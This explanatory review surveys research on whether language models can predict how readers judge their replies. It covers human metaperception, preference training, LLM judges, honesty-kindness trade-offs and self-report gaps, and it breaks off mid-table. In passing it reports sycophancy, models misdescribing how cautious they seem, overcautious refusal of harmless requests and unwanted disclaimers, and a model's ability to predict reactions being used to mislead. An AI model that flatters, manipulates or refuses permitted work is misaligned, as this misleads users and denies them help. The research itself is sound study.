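# Do language models know how their outputs come across to readers?

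## What it means for a model to know how it comes across

Language models are AI systems that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Readers judge this text much as they judge a person talking to them, finding it warm or cold, convincing or weak, honest or evasive. Few researchers have directly tested whether a model can predict those judgments of its own writing, so most of the evidence comes from studies with other purposes.

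Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to sign the lease on a shop, and it replies, "Don't sign. The rent is more than your best month's sales, and you have no savings to cover the gap." When asked to describe this reply, the model calls it "frank", but five readers call it "cold". Both words may be fair, since a text can be frank and cold at once. The model knows how its reply comes across if it could have predicted the word "cold" before anyone supplied it.

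An *outward self-model* is whatever lets a model predict how people will judge its own outputs. The term covers any mechanism, which could be just a good general sense of how people react to prose. To test for an outward self-model, a researcher can show the model a reply it wrote about a lease, ask how warm readers will find it on a scale of one to ten, and compare the answer with readers' own ratings.

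A *self-description* is what a model says it is generally like, without referring to any particular output. For example, a chatbot might strongly agree on a personality questionnaire that it is considerate. One cold reply doesn't refute this, so to test it a researcher needs either the impressions that many people form over many conversations or a record of how the model behaves in them.

An *internal-state report* is a model's statement about what is going on inside it, such as "I am 90% sure this lease is a mistake" or a claim about which considerations produced its advice. Readers can't settle whether such a report is true, because the evidence has to come from the model's internal computation or, for confidence, from how often the answers it is 90% sure of turn out right.

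A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. For example, it could forecast a warmth rating of 3 for the lease reply, yet describe itself as a warm assistant and misreport its own confidence. The distinction also matters for honesty, because a writer who can predict how readers will react to a sentence can use that ability to soften a hard truth or to make a false claim more convincing.

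### Order and level

A forecast of readers' reactions can go wrong in two ways that a single accuracy score tends to blur. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions put the cases in order, usually expressed as a correlation with the true ratings, where 1 means a perfect straight-line match and 0 means no linear relation. *Bias* is how far the predictions run too high or too low on average. If readers give answer $i$ a rating $r_i$ and the model predicts $p_i$, then over $n$ answers

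$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i), \qquad \text{discrimination} = \operatorname{corr}(p, r).$$

In a hypothetical example, readers rate five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for warmth on a ten-point scale, and three models predict those ratings.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
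| Model A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | perfect (1.0) | +2 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | none | 0 |
| Model C | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | perfect (1.0) | 0 |

Suppose two models predict how warm readers will find each of their answers. Model A's predictions are all two points too high, but they rank the answers in the right order. Model B predicts the readers' average rating for every answer, so its predictions don't distinguish warm answers from cold ones. (The correlation between its predictions and the readers' ratings is undefined, because its predictions never vary.) Yet Model B's average error is 1.2 points and Model A's is 2, so anyone who compared them by average error alone would choose Model B.

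Model A's fault is also much easier to repair. Subtracting two from every prediction makes it right every time, whereas adding or subtracting a constant can't fix a wrong ordering. For a model that has to choose between two drafts, only discrimination matters. For a model that has to decide whether a draft is warm enough to send to a grieving person, bias matters too, since Model A would approve answers that readers find chilly. Even together, bias and discrimination can miss an error. Model C gets the order and the average exactly right, but its predictions span less than half a point when the true range is four, so it badly underestimates how cold the coldest answer is.

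### Readers disagree

Real readers differ in how they rate the same answer, though so far we have treated them as sharing a single rating. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) pooled 263 samples in which people rated the personality of 44,178 others, and measured, among other things, how well two raters of the same person agree. They used the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism). The correlation between two individual raters was generally between 0.30 and 0.45. Strangers who had only a person's writing or electronic messages to go on agreed far less, with correlations ranging from 0.09 for emotional stability to 0.23 for extraversion.

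Those text figures rest on three or four studies and about 240 people, so they are rough. The raters were also judging a writer's character through the text, and readers may well agree better about whether a paragraph is cold than about whether its author is disagreeable. Still, they are a warning about what a handful of raters can establish. If two single readers agree at $r$, the average of $k$ readers has a reliability of

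$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Connelly and Ones work out that five raters are enough to push this above 0.80 when $r$ is 0.45, and that ten are needed when $r$ is 0.30. For agreeableness judged from text, where they found 0.18, the same formula gives 19. A study that collects three ratings per answer, and finds that a model predicts their average poorly, may have learned more about the three raters than about the model. (Researchers can correct a correlation for this kind of noise.)

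Adding more readers won't help, though, when readers really disagree. Say ten people rate the lease reply for warmth. Five have run shops before, take the bluntness as a kindness, and give it 8. The other five have high hopes for their first business and give it 2. The average is 5, so a model that predicts 5 matches the average exactly but is off by three points for every reader. Knowing "how readers will react" might therefore mean knowing the average or knowing how a particular reader will react. The second is a good deal harder, for people as well as models.

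### How well people do it

Psychologists call a person's belief about how others see them a *metaperception*, and they have measured its accuracy for decades. The classic review, *Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993), reanalysed eight studies with 569 participants. Each participant met or lived with several others, rated them, and guessed the ratings they received in return. Because everyone had several partners, the analysis could test separately whether people know how others see them in general and whether they know which particular person sees them in an unusually good or bad light.

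For personality traits, the average correlation was 0.51 for the general skill and 0.13 for the particular skill. For liking, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.18, so people had a fair idea of whether they were popular but very little idea of who especially liked them. They also underestimated how much opinions of them varied. A fixed belief about the impression they make on everybody accounted for 55% of the variation in their guesses. Almost none came from expecting some judges to be harsher than others, although some judges plainly were.

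Kenny and DePaulo argue that people mostly guess how others see them by consulting their view of themselves and assuming that others share it, rather than by reading the other person. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between how people rated themselves and how they thought others rated them was at least 0.51 in every study that measured it. Socially anxious people expected to make a poor impression, and in the two studies that could check, others did rate them lower. They could have been right by relying on that expectation and ignoring the conversation. A language model could likewise guess correctly by applying a fixed, roughly correct picture of itself to every text it writes, and a test on a single answer wouldn't reveal this.

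Most of those participants met face to face. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* (Wu and Zheng, 2019) reports an experiment that is closer to a model's situation. Chinese university students gave the researchers their last 20 social media posts and predicted how strangers would judge their personality from them. The researchers removed names, pictures, likes and comments, and 14 to 16 strangers then read each student's posts. The table compares the readers' average rating with the students' predictions and with the students' ratings of themselves on an ordinary questionnaire.

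| Trait | Students' predictions vs one reader | Students' predictions vs readers' average | Students' self-ratings vs readers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Wu and Zheng call the students' predictions "quite accurate", which seems generous. The correlations are mostly distinguishable from zero, but they are small, and they roughly halve when the target is one reader's impression instead of the average across readers. The last column shows that, for extraversion and neuroticism, students' predictions of readers' impressions were barely more accurate than their descriptions of themselves, as one would expect from Kenny and DePaulo's account. For openness, the predictions were less accurate than the self-descriptions.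 They correlated at 0.74 with the impression students *wanted* to make and at 0.10 with the one they made.

These results are about order, but people also make systematic errors about level. In *The illusion of transparency*, Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (1998) found that people overestimate how well others can detect their internal states. Liars, for example, thought their lies were easier to spot than they were. They suggest that people start from their own vivid experience of, say, nervousness, and adjust too little for the fact that others don't share it. Kruger, Epley and colleagues found a similar overconfidence about writing in *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005). Across five experiments, people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail, including how well they could convey whether a remark was sarcastic or serious. The sender "hears" the intended tone, which the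 recipient has to infer from the words alone.

A language model can make a version of this mistake whether or not it has an inner life. It often writes its reply after a developer's instructions and working notes, neither of which the reader sees. If the instructions call for gentleness and are still in view when the model predicts how its reply will come across, the prediction could lean towards "gentle" even when the reply is curt. Readers may not correct this impression. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reviews evidence that people in conversation stop to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, but are less likely to do so when they know they are addressing an artificial agent.

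People can underestimate or overestimate how good an impression they make. An account of first-impression research from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes studies in which people underestimated how positively both new acquaintances and people they knew well saw them on most traits. Wu and Zheng cite earlier work in which Facebook users thought their profiles made a better impression than they actually did. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the setting, so a study of models has to measure it.

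Discussions of chatbots often cite another human figure, the correlation between people's ratings of their own Big Five traits and other people's ratings of them. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes an average of 0.36, from a meta-analysis by Connolly and colleagues (2007). This is a benchmark for self-description, since participants in such studies don't have to guess how others see them. Correlations also vary widely around this average. In Connelly and Ones's larger collection, the correlation for extraversion was 0.48 when a family member did the rating and 0.22 when a stranger did. For agreeableness, the figures were 0.37 and 0.09. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* found higher agreement among 921 volunteers, between 0.63 and 0.72 on four of the five traits and 0.42 on openness. A chatbot's users are closer to strangers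 than to family, so the lower figures are the fairer comparison.

None of these numbers is a pass mark for a model. Most are correlations across people, which measure whether those whom others see as warm also believe they are seen that way. A test of a model's outward self-model usually compares texts from one writer and checks whether the answers it expects to seem warm are the ones that do. The human results are more useful as a guide to what goes wrong and to how low a correlation can be and still be respectable.

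### Preference training and LLM judges

*Preference training* complicates the comparison between language models and people. After a model has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing, developers usually train it further on judgments of its outputs. In a common version, people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that it is more likely to produce replies the second model scores highly. Readers' reactions therefore help shape how the model writes, but training could make its replies more pleasing without giving it any ability to predict how pleasing a given reply will be.

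The second is the *LLM judge*, a large language model that researchers use in place of a human rater to score a text on a given scale. This is cheap and fast enough to cover thousands of answers. But a judge's score is a prediction of what people would think, and it can be wrong. If a model's forecasts agree with an LLM judge's ratings, that may be only because the two favor the same kinds of text, particularly if they come from the same developer or learned from similar data. A study of how readers react therefore needs ratings from some human readers, or at least a check that the judge agrees with them on the kind of text in question.

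### Would another model do as well?

Suppose a study avoids all these problems. It has plenty of human readers, reports discrimination and bias separately, and finds that a model's forecasts for its own answers correlate with the readers' ratings at 0.6. This result is useful, but it may not show that the model knows something about *itself*. Perhaps anyone who saw the lease reply could tell that people would find it cold.

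The control is to give a different model the same request and reply and ask it for the same forecast. If it also reaches 0.6, a general understanding of readers is enough to explain the success of the model that wrote the reply. That model's forecasting ability is still an outward self-model in the sense used here, and a model could use it to comfort or mislead, but it isn't *privileged access*, meaning a model's knowledge of itself that another model with the same evidence couldn't match.

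A model may predict readers' reactions to its own text better than an outside model does simply because it is better at predicting reactions to any text. To test this, each model should predict readers' reactions to both models' texts. Suppose Model A's predictions for its own answers have a correlation of 0.6 with readers' reactions, and Model B's predictions for those answers have a correlation of 0.5. If A also beats B by 0.6 to 0.5 on B's answers, A is simply better at predicting readers' reactions. If B does better on its own answers, authorship accounts for some of the advantage. A study that tests only the author's predictions can't distinguish these cases, however high the correlation it reports.

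## Why training might teach a model about its readers

Developers don't usually train a language model to predict how readers will react to its replies. A model might still learn to, because both main stages of its training contain information about people's reactions. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to continue text that includes some readers' comments. The second stage, preference training, uses people's judgments of the model's replies.

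### What pretraining offers

Suppose a forum thread contains a curt answer, followed by the comment "No need to be rude." A model learning to predict the thread word by word will predict that comment better if it has learned which answers people find rude. Over millions of threads, training favors learning which features of a text provoke which responses.

How much of this a model can learn depends on how developers prepare the text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection that keeps each question from the StackExchange forums in one document with its answers and comments. The accepted answer comes first and the others follow in order of votes, so the order shows which answers people liked. *Dolma* (2024), which describes another large collection, reports that models performed better after training on separate Reddit posts and comments than on whole threads. A model trained that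 way may see both a curt answer and the complaint about it, but in separate documents.

Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) complain in *Large Content And Behavior Models To Understand, Simulate, And Optimize Content* that the usual training datasets strip out likes, shares and replies. When they trained a model on videos and tweets with viewers' behavior put back in, it predicted that behavior better than GPT-4, a much larger general model. Ordinary pretraining evidently hadn't taught everything a model could learn about how viewers react. The reactions that remain in pretraining data are also mostly to other people's writing, so they can help a model forecast reactions to its own replies only as far as those replies resemble what it has read.

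### What preference training adds

Preference training adds reactions to the model's own outputs. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, argues that it also adds a model of the listener. On this account, a speaker needs to come up with plausible sentences and anticipate how a listener will take them. The pretrained model generates the sentences, and the *reward model*, a second model that scores replies during preference training, predicts how a listener will take them. Nguyen calls the reward model a "theory-of-mind listener".

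While training the language model to earn high scores, developers often penalize it for straying too far from its original behavior. Let $S_0(u)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $u$, $R(u)$ the reply's score, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is a model that gives each reply with probability

$$S^*(u) \propto S_0(u)\, e^{R(u)/\beta}.$$

Say the original model answers the question about the shop lease bluntly 80% of the time and gently 20% of the time. The reward model scores the blunt reply 1 and the gentle one 3, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying 0.8 by $e^1$ and 0.2 by $e^3$ gives 2.17 and 4.02, so the trained model answers gently 65% of the time. The trained model no longer needs the reward model, because its output probabilities already reflect the scores. Nguyen compares this to caching, where a system stores the result of a calculation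 to avoid repeating it.

Anyone who has both versions of the model can reverse the calculation. The odds of a gentle reply rose by a factor of about 7.4, which is $e^2$, so the two scores must differ by 2. The trained model's behavior therefore contains information about what raters like, but recovering it requires comparing the trained model with the original, which the trained model can't normally do.

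A score also conveys little information about a rater's reaction. As Nguyen points out, 6 out of 10 for a summary doesn't show whether it should be shorter or more faithful to the original. Likewise, a low score for the lease reply doesn't show whether the rater found it cold or wrong. The reward model also predicts only a rater's immediate verdict, not what happens when somebody acts on the advice. Nguyen allows that a model could learn finer distinctions elsewhere, for example by imitating written records of people's thoughts.

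### Why good habits need not include a forecast

A model could please raters by following simple habits, such as acknowledging the user's hopes before giving bad news, without representing how anyone will feel about the result. Whether such habits are enough is a special case of an old question about whether an agent needs a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents do need one. If an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, contains enough information to work out how the environment responds to each action.

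If $P$ is the true probability of some response and $\hat P$ the estimate recovered from the policy, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the greatest number of steps in the goals and $\delta$ is how far the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. For a response that happens half the time, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps pins down the probability to within 0.1.

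Richens and colleagues also proved that this fails for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, its policy places no limits on any single probability. Preference training usually rewards one reply at a time, so it is more like this case. Suppose a model always correctly prefers a gentle reply to a blunt one. People might approve of the gentle reply 90% of the time and the blunt one 80%, or the rates might be 20% and 10%. The model's choice shows only that people approve of the gentle reply more often, and the model could have learned to make that choice without learning either rate.

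A chatbot trained to close a sale over a long conversation would come closer to meeting the main theorem's conditions. But the theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its environment, and a customer's state of mind is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden information and to agents that act partly at random, as language models usually do, although random behavior makes the estimate less accurate.

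Even when a policy contains a model of the environment, the agent may be unable to report it. Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and inferring the probabilities from which one it pursues, without asking the agent for them. They state that their theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A language model might likewise soften its wording appropriately and still give a poor answer when asked how warm readers will find the text. Researchers can use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to look for knowledge that the model doesn't report, such as how trustworthy a text will seem.

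### Three routes to a correct forecast

If a model correctly predicts that readers will give the lease reply a 3 for warmth, it could have done so in several ways.

The model may have read the finished reply the way any judge would. Pretraining is a likely source of this skill, which doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

Or the model may have had privileged access to how it produced the reply. For example, it might have nearly produced softer wording, and some trace of this might affect its forecast. Any advantage over an equally skilled outside model should then appear only on its own replies. But readers respond only to the words in front of them, so privileged access can help only by making up for flaws in how the model judges those words. It could also make the forecast worse, just as people who know they are lying overestimate how obvious their lies are.

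Finally, the model may have repeated a description of AI assistants that it learned in training. Many texts describe assistants as helpful, polite and honest, and developers often train chatbots to describe themselves in those terms. A model could forecast that readers will find everything it writes warm and be right most of the time. Its forecasts would have little bias, but they wouldn't distinguish the replies readers find warm from the ones they don't.

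These explanations lead to different predictions when a researcher changes the conditions of the test.

| What the researcher does | Reading the text | Privileged access | Learned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks an equally skilled outside model | It does as well | It does worse on the author's replies | It does as well if it applies the same description |
| Gets the model to write some unusually cold replies | Forecasts fall | Forecasts fall | Forecasts barely change |
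| Shows the model its reply without the instructions and notes behind it | Little change | Any advantage shrinks | Little change |
| Says that a rude stranger wrote the reply | Little change | Any advantage may shrink | Forecasts fall |

Real forecasts may mix all three. A model might start from the learned description and adjust it slightly for the text, so its forecasts would be in the right order but too close together.

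### Judging text and producing it

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested whether models that produce suitable language can also judge it, and the reverse. They studied pragmatics, the side of language that depends on context and shared assumptions as well as literal meaning, and used three tasks:

- **False assumptions.** A good answer to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there is no such king. The researchers used two German sets of prompts on politically sensitive topics, with replies that earlier studies had collected from three models. Human annotators had labeled each reply as accepting the false assumption, rejecting it or unclear. A model succeeded as a speaker if its reply rejected the assumption, and as a judge if it gave a reply the same label as the annotators.
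- **Word choice.** German speakers, like English ones, say "the sun" rather than "a sun", because there is only one. Models either chose between two words to fill a gap or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate.
- **Deduction.** Models either supplied a color that made a conclusion follow from some statements or judged whether a given conclusion followed.

Fourteen models did the second and third tasks. The table gives accuracy for seven of them, first for producing and then for judging.

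| Model | False assumptions (scenarios) | False assumptions (claims) | Word choice | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.60 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.16 / 0.44 | 0.21 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.38 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Qwen-3-14B | – | – | 0.42 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.41 |
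| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.32 / 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge much better than they produce, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. Guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, and Mistral-7B scored about that on false assumptions. In deduction, guessing "true" or "false" is right about half the time, and most models did no better. Several of the lowest scores reflect answers in the wrong format. Only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments on deduction were usable, and none of Qwen-3-14B's colors were.

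Word choice is the fairest comparison because models had two options both when judging and when producing. Ten of the 14 models judged better than they produced. The main problem was that models tended to write "a" where the context called for "the", even though they recognized this mistake in finished sentences. This weakens the case that a model which can tell how a text comes across will write accordingly.

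GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest models in the study, did the opposite. They chose the right word every time but misjudged 14% and 18% of the finished sentences, respectively. Here, good writing didn't guarantee good judgment, as one would expect from the theoretical argument. The researchers used only one prompt for judging, which may partly explain the failures.

The false-assumption task comes closest to testing whether a model knows how its own replies come across, because the standard was human readers' judgments of the replies. Sieker and Zarrieß compared success in the two roles item by item, which suggests that each model judged its own replies, but they don't state this outright. If so, their figures for GPT-4o on false claims allow a rough calculation. Of every 100 replies, it labeled 63 correctly, and about 38 of those had rejected the false claim. Of the 37 it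 labeled wrongly, only about 2 had. GPT-4o therefore recognized about 38 of its 40 good replies but only about 25 of its 60 poor ones, a strong tendency to miss its own failures that isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 63%.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

People often have to balance telling the truth against sparing someone's feelings. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of how people strike this balance. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits that model to the choices of language models.

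Imagine that a friend asks how their cake tasted, and you think it deserves one star out of five. The mathematical model assumes that you value a remark for three reasons: it tells your friend what you really think, it makes them feel good, and it makes you look suitably honest or kind. In symbols, the value of remark $u$ when your true opinion is $s$ is

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_L(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_L(s \mid u)}[V(s)] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \ln P_L(\phi \mid u).$$

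After hearing the remark, the listener assigns probability $P_L(s \mid u)$ to your true opinion. The middle term is the number of stars, $V(s)$, that the listener will infer on average. In the last term, $\phi$ is the balance of honesty and kindness you want to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The weights $\omega$ are how much each goal matters to you. You choose each remark with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha U(u)}$, so you are more likely to choose remarks with a higher value, and a larger $\alpha$ means that you pick the best one more consistently.

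The listener in this formula isn't naive. On hearing "amazing", they consider both that the cake was amazing and that you were being nice.

*The alignment model of indirect communication* describes a simpler version with only the first two goals, which is enough to show the trade-off. In this made-up example, the last three columns give each remark's value under different weights on honesty and kindness.

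| Remark | Chance listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | Honesty 0.8, kindness 0.2 | 0.5 each | Honesty 0.2, kindness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.3 | **0.08** | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.40 | 2.2 | −0.29 | **0.64** | 1.58 |
| "Amazing" | 0.02 | 4.6 | −2.21 | 0.34 | **2.90** |

A speaker who mostly values honesty says "terrible", one who mostly values kindness says "amazing", and one who values both equally says "not amazing".

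Yoon and colleagues found much the same in 202 people, who chose what to say about things like a friend's poem. When asked to be both honest and kind about bad work, they favored indirect phrases such as "it wasn't terrible". The model with all three goals accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices.

Murthy and colleagues gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI similar stories and eight phrases to choose from. They then estimated the weights on goals such as honesty and appearances that best matched each model's choices. By default, the models leaned towards honesty. Versions that reasoned before answering projected more honesty, as measured by $\phi$, which was higher by 0.23 for a small amount of reasoning and 0.21 for a medium amount. Instructions to make someone feel good reduced the weight on honesty and raised the weight on appearances, and had a larger effect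 on the models than on people. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for *sycophancy*, which means flattering or agreeing with a user more than the facts warrant.

They also tracked two small open models, Qwen and Llama, through further preference training. Ratings that stressed truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on honesty, and ratings that stressed being helpful and harmless led to more weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, yet differences between Qwen and Llama persisted whichever ratings the researchers used. Preference training does seem to leave a mark that reflects what raters value, but in this experiment it adjusted tendencies that were already there. (Both models had already had training in following instructions.)

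The researchers built the listener into their formula, so the weights don't show that a language model imagines one. They asked each model whether phrases such as "not amazing" fit a given number of stars, then used the formula to calculate the rest of the listener's reasoning. A model that had merely memorized the rule "one star, say 'not amazing'" would receive the same weights as one that worked out how the baker would feel. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that a procedure for fitting beliefs and desires to behavior can assign them even to an agent that acts at random.

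The weights also depend on which goals the researchers include. For people trying to be both honest and kind, Yoon and colleagues estimated the weight on honesty at 0.36 with all three goals in the formula and 0.64 without the kindness term. The full formula explained 97% of the variation in people's choices and the reduced one explained 96%, although a stricter statistical comparison strongly favored the full one. Murthy and colleagues found that their fitted weights predicted new choices better than randomly drawn weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 against 0.06. This shows that the weights capture something stable about each model's behavior, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation.

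A better test would change the listener and keep the cake the same. Researchers could add to the story that this baker hears "not amazing" as an insult. A model that anticipates reactions should then choose a different phrase, while one that relies on a memorized pairing should not. Researchers could also ask the model what the baker will conclude from each phrase and compare its answers with those of real bakers. Murthy and colleagues didn't ask any human listeners how the chosen phrases came across, so their results show how models balance honesty and kindness, but not whether models know how that balance affects listeners.

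## Questionnaires compared with readers' impressions

Researchers often ask a language model to describe itself by giving it a questionnaire. The model reads a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its answers describe the model in general, not a particular reply. If people who have read its replies rate it on the same traits, researchers can check whether this self-description matches their impressions.

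### Twenty-five models and their readers

Most such studies used questionnaires written for people, so a poor match might have meant only that human personality traits describe chatbots badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoided this problem by using 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

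Contreras then looked for sets of statements on which the models' answers rose and fell together, and found five traits:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing enthusiasm.
- **Deference:** sticking to what the user asked and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
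- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers to do more.

The models' self-descriptions were very consistent. When Contreras compared scores from the first 15 runs with scores from the last 15, the correlation was at least 0.96 for every trait.

To find out how the models came across, Contreras had each of them reply five times to each of 20 everyday requests, which produced 2,500 replies. Of these, 151 people rated 300 on all five traits, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) each scored every reply except those by their own developer's models.

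| Trait | Self-description vs readers | Self-description vs LLM judges | Readers vs LLM judges | Reliability of readers' ratings | Self-description vs readers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
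| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

These correlations are across models, so a high figure in the first column would mean that models that describe themselves as cautious, for example, also tend to be the ones readers find cautious. The average is only 0.09. Readers and LLM judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that accurate self-descriptions could have captured.

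### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Some of the mismatch could come from the readers. If a second group rated the same models, its averages would differ somewhat from the first group's, and no self-description could match both perfectly. The *reliability* of the ratings is the expected correlation between two such sets of averages. Contreras estimated it by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, comparing the halves and adjusting for their smaller size.

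If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the self-descriptions and $r_{yy}$ the reliability of the readers' ratings, the highest correlation a study can expect to observe is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}.$$

Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of what the correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable. For verbosity, $r_{xx}$ is 0.99 and $r_{yy}$ is 0.31, so the ceiling is about 0.55. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by the ceiling gives about 0.71, the value in the last column of the table.

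The correction makes the result for verbosity look better without strengthening the evidence. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by the ceiling gives roughly −0.3 to 1.3, which includes everything from a mild negative relation to a perfect match. Contreras found better support in a separate analysis that compared the models on one request at a time. The correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 requests, a result that would be unlikely by chance. Verbosity was the only trait to pass this test.

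Models that call themselves verbose don't write noticeably longer replies. Self-described verbosity had a correlation of 0.12 with word count and 0.35 with the number of offers to do more. Contreras suggests that the self-description reflects how much a model adds unasked, which readers notice separately from length.

For the other four traits, the correction changes little. Guardedness is the clearest case. Readers' ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges' ratings, yet they had no positive relation to the models' self-descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but readers rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while readers rated it slightly more guarded than average.

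The choice of requests may explain part of this. Only four of the 20 gave models much reason to be cautious. A model's tendency to decline doubtful requests won't show when someone wants a restaurant recommendation. On those four requests, the correlation for guardedness was 0.35, though each model had only six to nine ratings and the confidence interval just included zero. (An earlier version of the analysis also reported a positive correlation across all the requests, but it disappeared when Contreras fixed an error in how reverse-worded statements were scored.) So the study leaves open whether models have some idea how cautious they seem when caution is called for.

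### Agreement with LLM judges

For Responsiveness, the broad "good assistant" trait, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with readers' ratings. A researcher using only LLM judges would have concluded that models have a fair idea of how responsive they seem.

Part of the gap may be noise, since the judges rated over eight times as many replies as the people did. But correcting for unreliability raises the readers' figure only to 0.26. Contreras also checked whether length, formatting and exclamation marks explained the agreement between the judges and the self-descriptions. Holding these constant raised the correlation to 0.67. Contreras suggests that the judges and the models describing themselves share a standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

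The statistical evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, which wouldn't be significant after adjusting for testing five traits. Contreras also tried a stricter test. If a single underlying quality explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-descriptions and readers' impressions should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

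The practical warning holds even if this gap is due to chance. Researchers often use several judges and check that they agree, but this can't reveal a preference that all the judges share. Judges can also apply quite different standards from readers. Their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human readers' ratings, so the judges were close to simply measuring length.

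### Self-ratings that repeat the instructions

Zou and colleagues had earlier studied chatbots that, unlike Contreras's models, were instructed to have particular personalities. They built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each instructed to be high or low on one Big Five trait. The instructions used adjectives such as "extremely kind". Each chatbot also had a task, such as planning a trip or interviewing a job applicant. One person chatted with each chatbot, for eight or nine turns on average, and then rated its personality. The chatbots also rated themselves on the same traits.

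The table shows the average ratings for the job interviewers, with ten chatbots behind each figure.

| Assigned trait | Self-rating, high version | Self-rating, low version | Users' rating, high version | Users' rating, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
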